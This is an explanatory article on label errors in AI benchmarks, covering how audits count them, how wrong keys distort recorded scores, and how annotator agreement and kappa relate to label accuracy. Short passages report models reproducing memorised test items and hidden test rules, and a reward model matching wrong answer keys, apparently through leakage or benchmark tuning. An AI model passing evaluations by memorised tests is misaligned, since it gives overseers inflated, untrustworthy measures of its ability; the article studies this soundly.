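# Label errors in evaluation benchmarks: their effect on measured performance and how label accuracy is estimated after double review

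## What a label error is and how benchmark labels are made

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure how well an AI model performs. Each item has a *gold label*, the answer that the benchmark's makers treat as correct. A grader, usually a program, compares the model's answers with the gold labels and counts the matches. Companies quote these scores when they release a model, and public leaderboards use them to rank models. A *label error* is a gold label that is wrong or that leaves out another correct answer. Benchmarks usually contain some label errors, so a model can lose points for correct answers.

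### One item, from question to score

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One question asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system changes US net exports and US gross domestic product (GDP). The gold label is that both fall, which is wrong. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so if a household pays $500 for the imported system, consumption rises by $500, net exports fall by $500, and GDP doesn't change. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave the question to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all twelve chose lower net exports and unchanged GDP, so they were all marked wrong under the original key.

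Four quantities describe what happens when items like this one sit among thousands of sound ones:

- The *recorded score* (s) is the share of items on which the model matches the gold label.
- The *true accuracy* (a) is the share of items on which the model is in fact right.
- The *label error rate* (e) is the share of items whose gold label is a label error.
- The *label accuracy* is one minus the label error rate.

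Anyone who has the gold labels and the model's answers can compute the recorded score s exactly. Computing the label error rate, label accuracy and true accuracy requires knowing the right answers, so in practice people estimate them. For example, a benchmark of 1,000 items with 60 label errors has a label error rate of 6% and a label accuracy of 94%. A model that matches the gold label on 880 items has a recorded score of 88%, but these figures don't determine its true accuracy, which also depends on how it answered the 60 mislabeled items.

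### Four kinds of faulty item

The simplest fault is a *wrong key*. One problem in SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, is to find how many balloons Jake brought to the park, given that Allan brought 5 and Jake brought 6 and then bought 3 more there. The gold label is 9, as *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) points out, but the correct answer is 6.

Harder questions have the same fault, but it is less obvious. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. One question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes the next piece of text and a target model accepts or rejects it. It asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model is used for both. The acceptance probability is the ratio of the target's probability for the proposed text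 to the draft's, capped at 1. With identical models the ratio is 1, so the rate is exactly 1. The answer key gave a rate below 1 because the original solution included small numerical differences between two ways of running the computation on a graphics chip.

Other items have several defensible answers, but the key contains only one. GQA, a set of questions about images, includes the question "Which place is it?" with "road" as its gold label. *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'* (2021) notes that some people would answer "street". In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-check 5,700 MMLU questions. The re-check found a formal logic question whose key lists (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and the equivalent formula F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect.

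A question may also have *no correct answer*. In another SVAMP problem, a grasshopper jumps 13 inches, which is "2 inches farther than the grasshopper", and the question asks how far the frog jumped. The gold label, 11, would be right if the second "grasshopper" were "frog". In multiple-choice sets, the right option may be missing, which Gema and colleagues suggest can happen when someone cuts five options down to four.

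Finally, a grader may reject a correct answer because of its format. Stanford AI Lab describes a grader that accepts "4" but marks "$4.00" wrong. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a benchmark where the correct answer was "$5" and the system rejected both "5 dollars" and "$5.00".

A gold label is a label error if it is wrong or leaves out a defensible answer. If a question has no correct answer, any label is an error, so an auditor has to rewrite or drop the question. Format failures in the grader are not label errors. If the gold label is "4" and the grader rejects a correct answer because of its format, the label is right and the grading program needs fixing. These failures still lower a model's score, so an audit of the labels alone can find no errors even when the recorded score is too low.

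### Why auditors' counts differ

Published audits make these distinctions differently. A team at Stanford AI Lab reviewed the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, together with the grades that models had received on HELM, a public leaderboard. The team found about 30 questions invalid. Of those, 93.3% were grading faults (28 questions), 3.3% were wrong keys (one) and 3.3% were ambiguous questions (one). The "invalid" rate is therefore about 30%, while the label error rate is 1%, or 2% if the ambiguous question counts as a label error.

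In an audit reported in *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning in language models, an AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the answer keys of 445 medical questions on which four leading models disagreed. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, checked every complaint, and 60 were upheld. The number of these that count as faults depends on how many rows of the following table are included, counting from the top.

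| What counts as a fault | Questions | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key only | 4 | 0.9% |
| Also outdated keys | 6 | 1.3% |
| Also keys with an equally defensible alternative | 21 | 4.7% |
| Also ambiguous or flawed questions | 60 | 13.5% |

The largest figure is fifteen times the smallest. By the definition above, there are at least 21 label errors, and there would be more if some of the ambiguous or flawed questions have no correct answer. The 445 questions were picked for the disagreement they caused, not at random, so none of these percentages is the label error rate of the whole benchmark.

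Some audits separate different kinds of label problems. *Label Errors in the Tobacco3482 Dataset* (2024) examines document images in ten categories. It reports 151 documents that fit no category and, separately, 583 (16.7%) that fit more than one, mostly because they are both reports and memos. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, covers ten datasets and separates labels with a clear correction from cases where both candidate labels apply or neither does. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) counts only "definitely wrong" labels, in samples of 200 per dataset, to keep debatable ones out of the total.

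Estimates are higher when they count other task defects along with wrong answers. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran an AI auditor over 168 benchmarks and found critical issues in more than 25.7% of tasks, but these include ambiguous task design and software environment conflicts as well as wrong answers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are "broken", a category that also covers more than wrong answer keys.

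Of the 2,500 items in HLE, Zhai and colleagues kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and set 689 aside as uncertain. The revised items make up 46% of the total, but they include some where only the written-out reference solution was at fault. Standard scoring doesn't use that solution, so 46% is not the label error rate.

The share of answers flagged as wrong also depends on how many reviewers must object. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the HLE benchmark, reports a disagreement rate of 18% from one expert review, which rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question.

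### Error and legitimate disagreement

An expert's disagreement with the answer key does not prove the key wrong, because on some items informed people differ and no single label is right. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates annotation errors from human label variation by the reason behind a label. An annotation error is a label assigned for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, a misreading of the instructions or a technical problem with the interface. Human label variation is the disagreement that remains when annotators have done the job properly, because the item is ambiguous or asks for a subjective judgement. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of human preferences between chatbot answers, more than 30% of examples contain disagreement, and pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

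Sources can disagree about the correct answer even to a factual question. One MMLU question is about how corrupt people perceived Ethiopia's political parties to be in 2013. Gema and colleagues found that data from Our World in Data seem to support the gold label, while Transparency International's Global Corruption Barometer conflicts with it.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) proposes a procedure for separating label errors from legitimate variation in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators explain each label they give and later judge whether the labels and explanations are valid. A label counts as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepts it, while differing labels that their annotators still accept count as variation. The procedure takes a lot of work, and it will miss a mistake if the annotator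 still believes the label is correct. For ambiguous items, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) suggests asking whether the given label makes sense at all, which takes less work. People can often say that a label is incorrect even when they could not agree on the correct one.

Disagreement over which of two chatbot replies is better differs only slightly from the "road" and "street" case. In that case both answers are correct, and accepting more answers fixes the key. When people disagree about chatbot replies, a longer list of accepted answers doesn't help, and the accurate record is the distribution of their judgements. An auditor who counts these disagreements as label errors raises e with cases that no correction can remove.

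### How labels are made

Many gold labels don't come from human annotators. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets and found that 277 reported no human annotation. Their labels came from web pages, automatic rules or other existing sources. Students assembled MMLU from freely available online material, and copying introduced some of its errors. In the college chemistry part, when a question ran over several lines in the source, its second half could become option A and option D could be lost. In ThaiExam, a set of Thai examination questions, the software that read the scanned pages sometimes misread the Thai numeral for seven as three, which is enough to invalidate an answer key.

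In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) traced wrong labels to mechanical labelling rules and to errors that later benchmarks had copied unchanged from their source datasets.

Where people do the labelling, the cheapest arrangement is one annotator per item, but then there is no second label to compare with the first to reveal a mistake. When two annotators work independently, many mistakes show up as disagreements. The share of items on which the two gave the same label is their *raw agreement*. The disagreements must then be resolved, a step called *adjudication*. An expert may decide each dispute, or the annotators may talk it through. With three or more annotators, a majority vote can decide. Statistical methods can also settle disputes by giving more weight to annotators with a better record. Among the publications where adjudication applied, Klie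 and colleagues found majority voting in 34%, manual decision in 14% and statistical weighting in about 1%. In 46% they could not tell how the final label was chosen.

*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) used this procedure on 500 items about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Two clinical experts answered the items and agreed directly on 326 (65.2%). Adjudication settled another 143 (28.6%), and the remaining 31 (6.2%) were dropped, nearly all because both experts had abstained. Most of the adjudicated disagreements were harmless. The two answers were interchangeable in 39.2% of these cases, and the difference had no clinical importance in another 36.4%. The disagreement was clinically significant in 8.4%, or about 12 items. The raw agreement of 65% therefore makes the labels look much worse than they were. However, these figures don't measure *shared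 errors*, which are items on which both experts made the same mistake and which never reach the adjudicator.

*Double-pass review* is any procedure in which every item gets two judgements. The second person may work independently, as in the myeloma study, or may see the first label and confirm or change it. The errors left after review and adjudication are the *residual error*. Measuring it requires checking a random selection of the finished labels, the *audit sample*. Klie and colleagues strongly recommend such a check, but only 18% of the publications with human annotation reported an error rate. About half reported an agreement figure.

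Benchmarks written by experts still contain label errors. For HLE, specialists wrote the questions and other specialists reviewed them, but Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. They also tested each question on leading models beforehand and rejected it if the models answered correctly. A question with a wrong answer key easily passes this filter because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Phan and colleagues estimated the expert disagreement rate for the public question set at 15.4%.

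Published label error rates range from a few percent in older image and text sets to over a third in some recent benchmarks that experts wrote. Klie and colleagues cite 5.8% for the image collection ImageNet and 6.1% for CoNLL-2003, a test of finding names in text.

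## How wrong labels lower or raise a score

When a gold label is wrong, a model loses a point for answering correctly and gains one for giving the same wrong answer as the label. The change in the recorded score is the number of points gained this way minus the number lost, so wrong labels can raise or lower it.

### The exact size of the distortion

Split a benchmark into its sound items, a share 1 − e of the total, and its mislabeled items, a share e. On the sound items, matching the gold label and being right are the same thing. Call the model's success rate there g. On the mislabeled items the two come apart, so they need two numbers: c is the share of mislabeled items that the model answers correctly, and m is the share on which it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Then

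- recorded score: s = (1 − e)g + em
- true accuracy: a = (1 − e)g + ec

Subtracting the second line from the first removes g and leaves

**s − a = e(m − c)**

This identity holds exactly, however the wrong labels arose, as long as every item has a right answer and the grader gives one point or none.

Take 1,000 items, of which 60 are mislabeled, and two models that are each right on 870 of the 940 sound items.

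| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on mislabeled items (c) | 0.8 (48 items) | 0.3 (18 items) |
| Matches the wrong key (m) | 0.1 (6 items) | 0.6 (36 items) |
| True accuracy (a) | 91.8% | 88.8% |
| Recorded score (s) | 87.6% | 90.6% |
| Distortion (s − a) | −4.2 points | +1.8 points |

Model A is three points better than model B, and the benchmark records it as three points worse.

Since m and c both lie between 0 and 1, the distortion is at most e in either direction. A model with a recorded score of 88% on a benchmark with 6% label errors therefore has a true accuracy between 82% and 94%. The gap between two models can be off by as much as 2e, because their distortions can point in opposite directions, as they do in the table. With 6% label errors and no other information, the leading model is certain to be more accurate only if its lead is more than 12 points.

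*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* gives m and c for 34 image classifiers on the mislabeled ImageNet items that reviewers could correct, about 2.9% of the set. NASNet-large, which matched the original labels most often, was right on 66.3% of these items and matched the wrong label on 19.6%. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, was right on 82.4% and matched the wrong label on 6.5%. These errors lower the scores of all 34 classifiers. By the identity, NASNet-large's score drops by about 1.4 points and ResNet-18's by about 2.2, so NASNet-large's lead over ResNet-18 looks almost a point bigger than it is.

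The exact values of c should be read with some caution. A ResNet-50 network picked out the suspect images and proposed the corrections, so c may partly measure how closely a classifier resembles that network. The twelve highest values all belong to networks from the PyTorch software library. The PyTorch version of ResNet-50 itself was right on 73.7% of the items, and the version from another library, Keras, was right on 66.8%.

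### Incomplete keys and questions with no answer

When a key leaves out another correct answer, a model that matches the key is still right, so the error can only lower the score. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with extra answer options written by language models, has items like this. In one item, about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the key is "zero", and a language model added "does not change" as a supposedly wrong option. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a study of flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, found that the share of items with this kind of fault rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. Some of the drop in scores between the two versions therefore comes from correct answers that the grader rejects.

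Format failures in the grader also lower scores, and the size of the effect is hard to measure afterwards. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, switched the affected free-text questions to multiple choice. Listing the options can make a question easier, so a higher score after the switch doesn't show how many points were lost to format failures.

Questions with no correct answer have no natural value of c. An auditor could set c to zero, but then every match with the key is undeserved credit, and even a perfect model has a true accuracy below 100%. It is cleaner to drop these items, as *Pervasive Label Errors* does with images on which reviewers could not agree on a single label. The auditor then has to recompute the recorded score too. Suppose 20 of the 60 faulty items have no correct answer, and a model with 880 matches got 5 of them on those 20. It has 875 matches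 on the remaining 980 items, or 89.3%. Dropping the 20 items raises its score by 1.3 points without correcting any labels, and lowers e to 40 out of 980, or 4.1%.

Both kinds of fault appear among the 107 medical questions that all twelve models missed in *From Small to Large*. One question refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain, so it belongs in the group to drop. In another, all twelve models chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer is to check the pulse. If the key is wrong, c = 1 and m = 0 for every model, and all twelve scores fall by the same amount. But no clinician settled which answer is right, and the models may all have made the same mistake.

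### Errors unrelated to the model

The simplest case is a random slip. Suppose each item has k options, label errors strike items at random, and each error replaces the right answer with one of the k − 1 wrong options, all equally likely. The mislabeled items are then no harder or easier than the rest, so c = a. On a mislabeled item the model is wrong with probability 1 − a, and its wrong answer coincides with the wrong key one time in k − 1. That gives m = (1 − a)/(k − 1), and the expected recorded score is

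**s = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/(k − 1)**

The first term counts correct answers on correctly labeled items, and the second counts wrong answers that happen to match a wrong label. With a = 0.95, e = 0.06 and k = 4, the first term is 0.893 and the second is only 0.001, so the score is 0.894. The model's actual failure rate is 5%, but its measured failure rate is 10.6%.

A little algebra puts the formula in a more useful form:

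s − 1/k = (1 − ek/(k − 1)) × (a − 1/k)

Random guessing has an accuracy of 1/k. Under the formula, label errors shrink the distance between every score and 1/k to a fixed fraction of its original size, which is 0.92 when e = 0.06 and k = 4.

| True accuracy | Recorded score | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94.0% | −6.0 points |
| 95% | 89.4% | −5.6 points |
| 70% | 66.4% | −3.6 points |
| 25% (guessing) | 25.0% | 0 |
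| 10% | 11.2% | +1.2 points |

Wrong labels raise the scores only of models that do worse than guessing. They lower the scores of models that do better, and the best models lose the most. Gaps between models are multiplied by the same factor of 0.92, so a true lead of 5 points becomes 4.6. For free-text answers, where a wrong answer is very unlikely to match a wrong label by accident, the factor is close to 1 − e.

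Wrong labels also increase sampling error. If they lower a score from 95% to 89.4% on 1,000 items, the standard error rises from about 0.7 points to about 1.0. Comparing two models item by item avoids most of this extra noise, because an item with a wrong key usually counts against both models.

A perfect model never matches a wrong label, so if a fraction e of the labels are wrong, it scores exactly 1 − e, or 94% here. In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved that no classifier can have a higher expected score on noisy labels if two conditions hold. The chance that an item is mislabeled may depend only on its true answer, and items in each class must receive the correct label more often than any single wrong one.

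If the first condition fails, a model can learn to predict the wrong labels and score above the ceiling. An auditor can detect this without knowing which labels are wrong. For example, if 940 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are labeled correctly, a model that scores 96% must have matched at least 20 of the 60 wrong labels. This check requires a good estimate of the error rate e, and it misses any model whose score is inflated but still below the ceiling.

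If wrong labels shrink every gap between models' scores by the same factor, they do not change the models' ranking, apart from sampling error. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that the order of two models is guaranteed to stay the same only if the error rate is the same for all items and all wrong labels are equally likely.

Label errors can reverse the ranking of two models when the errors are concentrated in one subject. Suppose half of a four-option benchmark is law, with 12% label errors, and half is mathematics, with none. One model has a true accuracy of 95% in law and 85% in mathematics, for an average of 90.0%. Another has 85% and 94%, for an average of 89.5%. The errors lower the law scores to 83.8% and 75.4%, so the recorded averages are 84.4% and 84.7%, which puts the weaker model ahead. This happens even if neither model is especially likely to choose the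 wrongly keyed answers, because the model that is better at law has more correct answers there to be marked wrong.

### What it takes to raise a good model's score

Wrong labels raise a model's score only if, among the mislabeled items, the model's answer matches the wrong label more often than it is correct. Because one answer can't do both, the model must be wrong on more than half of the mislabeled items for its score to rise.

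Wrong labels raise a model's score when, on the mislabeled questions, the model picks the wrong key more often than the correct answer. Let c be the fraction of these questions it answers correctly, and r the fraction of its wrong answers that match the wrong key. The model then matches the wrong key on a fraction m = r(1 − c) of the questions, so its score rises when c is below r/(1 + r). With four options and matches occurring at random, r is one third and the threshold is 25%, the same as the accuracy of guessing. The threshold is 37.5% if r is 0.6, and 50% if the model's mistakes always match the key.

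A model that is right on 95% of all items can gain from wrong labels only if its few errors are concentrated on the mislabeled items. Random errors don't produce that pattern, so the model's answers must be linked to the wrong labels in some way. Three links are likely: the test leaked into the training data, the model and the annotator share a misconception, or a similar model wrote the labels.

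#### The test leaked into the training data

A model that has memorized an item's labeled answer will repeat it whether or not it is correct. On leaked mislabeled items, m therefore approaches 1 and c approaches 0, the largest possible inflation of the score.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how literal this memory can be. In its experiment, four base models (models before any chat training) kept writing after they had answered a test question. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out other questions from the same test with their reference answers, although none of these questions was in its input. Over all its runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval (programming problems), 85% of OpenBookQA (science questions) and 80% of GSM8K. In one case it copied the misspelling "examble" from the original, so it would presumably copy a wrong reference answer too.

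*LastingBench* (2025) comes closer to testing this directly. It altered questions so that the original gold answer no longer fit, which in effect turned correctly labeled items into mislabeled ones. Several models still gave the original answer in some cases, even though "I don't know" was an allowed answer.

Leakage of test questions into training data raises scores by far more than wrong labels can. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. They measured how much higher each model's accuracy was on the original wording than on a paraphrase, then subtracted the same difference for a clean model. Training on the test set added 18.7 points on average. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) simulated heavy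 leakage of MMLU and found that the raw score overstated clean accuracy by 13.1 points on average.

The identity does not account for most of that inflation. On a correctly labeled item, a model that has memorized the answer key gives the right answer, so s and a rise together. The score is still misleading, because the model would do worse on new questions. Leakage widens the gap between s and a only on mislabeled items, and the gap still cannot exceed e. Correcting every label in a leaked benchmark will therefore remove a few points of inflation at most.

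It is less clear whether leakage favors some models over others. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions and got almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.997), which suggests that leakage had helped them all about equally. Those models come from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. The effect varied much more among the four newer models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. When leaked items earned no credit, two of them lost 1.3 and 1.5 points on average, a third lost 5.0, and ERNIE lost 16.6 and fell from first place to last. This method overstates the effect, since a model could have solved some leaked items anyway, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 15-point difference between models.

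Wrong answer keys can help detect leaks. Xiao and Cheng's comparison failed to detect models trained on the paraphrased questions, because those models had memorized the new wording instead of the old. But a paraphrased question keeps its key, so unusual agreement with wrong keys could still reveal such a model.

#### The model and the annotator share a misconception

People and models tend to choose the same plausible wrong answers, and a model trained on human labels can learn the annotators' habits. NASNet-large is probably an example. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so if the network's mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong ones, it would match the wrong label on about 0.03% of the mislabeled items, but it matched 19.6%. *Pervasive Label Errors* suggests that large networks learn systematic labeling mistakes more fully than small ones, or that their designers had tuned them on the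 same flawed labels. Its data can't distinguish between these explanations. NASNet-large's score was still lower than its true accuracy, because c was more than three times m.

Models also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on MMLU. When two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. This agreement was higher among more accurate models. Some of it probably comes from label errors in MMLU. If the key is wrong and two models both answer correctly, the comparison counts them as making the same mistake, and this happens most often with the most accurate models. The true rate of shared mistakes is therefore probably below 60%, though it could still be well above chance.

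#### A similar model wrote the labels

When a language model writes the answer key, its mistakes become the label errors. If the same model is then tested and gives the same answers, it scores 100%, which overstates its accuracy by e, the fraction of labels that are wrong.

Kim and colleagues graded other models on MMLU using one model's answers as the key. Models weaker than the one that supplied the key scored too high, especially those from the same company. Stronger models scored too low because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. The identity explains both results. A weak model often repeats the key's mistakes and rarely answers those questions correctly, so m is greater than c, while a strong model answers more of them correctly, which raises c.

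Taking the labels from a different company's model may not help much. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge other models' answers. The errors of their ten main judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and the correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies.

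### A reward model that agreed with the wrong keys

Land and Bikel may have found the clearest case of a single model whose score benefits from wrong labels. They collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and looked for items that stronger models get "wrong" more often than weaker ones. For each item, they fitted two curves relating a model's general ability to its chance of matching the key. The first curve assumes that a very able model always matches the key, and the second assumes that it never does. The method flags the item if the second curve fits better. GPT-5.4 then judged the labels after reading other models' arguments for and against each key. It judged 81% of the flagged items mislabeled or debatable, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, it judged 95% of the labels wrong.

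Six of the 114 models were reward models, which score chatbot answers and which developers use in training. Most of their benchmarks show two answers, and the gold label marks one as better. On flagged items of this kind, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched the gold label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers.

With two options, a model that doesn't match the wrong key is right, so c = 1 − m. If 5% of a two-option benchmark is mislabeled in this way, the Skywork model gains 0.05 × (0.78 − 0.22), or 2.8 points. A typical peer loses 1.2 points, so the wrong labels alone put Skywork 4 points ahead of that peer.

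The 38% needs some care. The method selects items on which able models reject the key, so low agreement among the other models is partly built in. That doesn't explain why one model is so far from the rest. There are several possible explanations:

- **Leaked data.** Land and Bikel note that the Skywork model learned from an unusually large pool of public preference data, which overlaps with the sources of the benchmarks. There is a precedent: the developers found test prompts in the training data of an earlier version and released a cleaned set, as they report in *Skywork-Reward* (2024). However, scores in most categories improved after the cleaning, so the leak doesn't seem to have been propping them up.
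- **Tuning to the benchmark.** If developers repeatedly choose the data or the model version that scores best on a public benchmark, they reward agreement with its wrong labels too. This can happen without a single test item entering the training data.
- **A shared rule of thumb.** Some of the wrong labels come from mechanical rules, for example one that always prefers an answer meeting a formal constraint. A model might have learned the same preference elsewhere. But the other five reward models show no such tendency, so it can't be a general habit of reward models.
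- **Mistakes by the detector.** Perhaps some flagged labels are correct and Skywork is right to agree with them. This can't account for much. Even if Skywork matched every one of the 19% of flagged items with sound labels, it would still have to match about 73% of the rest.

The developers' later paper, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), complicates the case for a leak. Land and Bikel describe the training data as 40 million pairs of answers, but according to the later paper, the developers discarded 14 million and trained the standard models on the 26 million curated pairs that remained. If copied labels explain the 78%, the wrong ones got through a filter meant to improve the data.

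Leaked data and tuning to the benchmark fit the evidence best, since both concern how this one model was built. Land and Bikel can't tell them apart, because the training data for the V2 models isn't public. New items made with the same mechanical rules would help. If the model's answers matched the wrong labels there too, it would have learned the rule. If not, leaked data or tuning would be the better explanation.

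### Contaminated questions in BenchMarker

Evidence from ordinary benchmarks is weaker. Balepur and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and called a question contaminated if a web search found it. They gave the questions to ten models. Averaged over the benchmarks, accuracy was 78% on contaminated questions and 76% on the others.

The benchmarks vary a lot around that two-point difference. Scores were higher on contaminated questions in only four of the 12 benchmarks, and slightly lower in the other eight. On MMLU, where about 45% of the questions were online, the score was 85% on contaminated questions and 75% on the rest.

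The measured difference may also arise partly because questions that appear online are easier to begin with, since many are old exam questions that people reuse as study aids. Xiao and Cheng avoid this problem by comparing each question with a paraphrase of itself. The search also missed many questions that human checkers found online, so the "clean" group contains contaminated ones, which would make the measured difference too small. Since Balepur and colleagues didn't check how often models matched wrong keys, their result concerns leakage in general, not the part of it that label errors cause.

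Their finding on badly written questions is more consistent. They checked each question against 19 rules from educational testing, such as having exactly one right answer and stating the question clearly. Average accuracy was 75% on questions that broke at least two rules and 84% on the others, and it was lower on the rule-breaking questions in all 11 benchmarks they could compare. Some of these faults are label errors by the definition used here and others are just confusing wording, but both mostly lower scores.

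### F1 and pass rates

The identity holds for accuracy. Other measures can react much more strongly to the same errors.

*F1* is common in tasks where a model has to find rare cases. It combines precision, the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of positive cases that it finds. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are truly positive, a perfect model finds exactly those 50, and annotators have wrongly marked 20 other items as positive. Against these labels, the model's accuracy falls to 98%, its recall falls to 50 out of 70, and its F1 falls from 1 to 0.83. A 2% label error rate lowers F1 by 17 points, so the rule that the distortion can't exceed the label error rate e does not hold for F1.

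*Pass rates* are common for programming tasks, where hidden tests replace the gold label. The identity still applies to whole tasks, but a solution usually has to pass every test. If each task has 20 tests, and each test has an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct solution, about 9.5% of tasks will have at least one faulty test. Some benchmarks also count a task as solved if any of several attempts passes, which raises m because a model has more chances to satisfy a faulty test by accident.

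Leaked tests can also distort scores when they check rules missing from the instructions. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents that work through a command line, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The hidden tests also check the range of each voice, which the instructions never mention. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the model Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges when asked to list the task's instructions. While solving tasks normally, the model stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so in one. On a task like this, a competent agent that follows the written instructions can fail, while an agent that remembers the tests passes.

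## What agreement between two annotators says about accuracy

Benchmark makers report agreement between two annotators far more often than label accuracy because measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the right answers. Agreement provides some information about accuracy, but estimating accuracy from it requires assumptions about how annotators make mistakes, and these assumptions are often false in real annotation.

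### How to compute kappa

Raw agreement can be high by luck alone. If two people answer "no" to 95% of items at random, they will agree on about 90% of them. *Kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

**κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)**

Here P_o is the raw agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

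*Inter-Coder Agreement for CL* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances from a dialogue into statements, requests for information and checks.

| | A: statement | A: request | A: check | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 46 | 6 | 0 | 52 |
| B: request | 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| B: check | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total for A | 46 | 44 | 10 | 100 |

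The diagonal cells count the items on which the annotators agree, so P_o = (46 + 32 + 10)/100 = 0.88. The chance term is found by multiplying the two annotators' shares for each label and adding the products, which gives 0.46 × 0.52 + 0.44 × 0.32 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.396. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.396)/(1 − 0.396), or about 0.80.

Related measures cover other cases. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two annotators, Krippendorff's alpha also allows missing labels, and weighted kappa gives partial credit when annotators choose nearby points on a rating scale.

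### From kappa to accuracy

Take a yes/no task in which half of the right answers are "yes". Two annotators are each right with probability p on every item, and their mistakes are independent. They agree if both are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Each says "yes" half the time, so the chance agreement is ½. Putting this into the formula gives

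κ = (p² + (1 − p)² − ½) / ½ = **(2p − 1)²**

Two annotators who are 90% accurate therefore agree on 82% of items and have a kappa of 0.64. Solving for p gives the accuracy that a given kappa implies:

**p = (1 + √κ) / 2**

A kappa of 0.80, for example, implies that each annotator is right on 94.7% of items. The equation has a second solution below 50%, which people normally ignore. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that two annotators who always answer a yes/no question wrongly will agree perfectly.

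If the annotators have different accuracies, p₁ and p₂, kappa becomes (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) and no longer determines either one. For example, kappa is 0.64 when both annotators are 90% accurate, but also when one is perfect and the other is 82% accurate.

With K equally common options and wrong answers spread evenly among them, the formula becomes κ = ((Kp − 1)/(K − 1))². *TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for travel planning, uses the version for raw agreement, p² + (1 − p)²/(K − 1). For each of 1,468 pairs of itineraries, three travel specialists chose the first, the second or neither. Two specialists agreed 71.7% of the time on average, which implies an accuracy of 83.9%. Under the same assumptions, all three should agree on about 59% of pairs, which matches the observed 59.0%.

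That check cannot detect errors that most specialists share. If most specialists lean toward the wrong answer on one pair in ten, their pattern of agreement could be exactly the same. The 83.9% would then measure how often a specialist gives the most common answer, and actual accuracy would be about 76%.

### When one class is rare

If the two annotators are still 90% accurate but only 5% of items are truly positive, they still agree on 82% of items. But each labels 14% of items positive, because false alarms among the many negatives outnumber the true positives. Chance agreement rises to 0.14² + 0.86² = 0.759, and kappa falls to (0.82 − 0.759)/(1 − 0.759), or about 0.25.

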